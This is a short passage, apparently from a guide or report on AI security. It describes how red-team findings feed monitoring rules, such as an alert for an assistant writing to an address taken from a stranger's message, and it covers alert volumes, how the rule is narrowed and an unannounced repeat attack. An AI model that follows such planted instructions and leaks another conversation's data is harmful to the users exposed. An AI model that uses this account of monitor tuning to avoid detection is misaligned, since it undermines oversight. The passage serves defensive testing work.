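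Red teaming and monitoring work better when each draws on the other's findings. Staff can turn an attack they discover in the logs into a test case for the next version, and they can turn Finding 7 into a monitoring rule that raises an alert when the assistant writes to an address it has just read in a stranger's message. If 0.5% of the assistant's 100,000 daily replies matched that rule, staff would get 500 alerts a day, most of them probably harmless. The developer could narrow the rule to replies that also contain information from another conversation. The red team would then repeat the attack without warning the staff and record how many messages got out before somebody stopped it.
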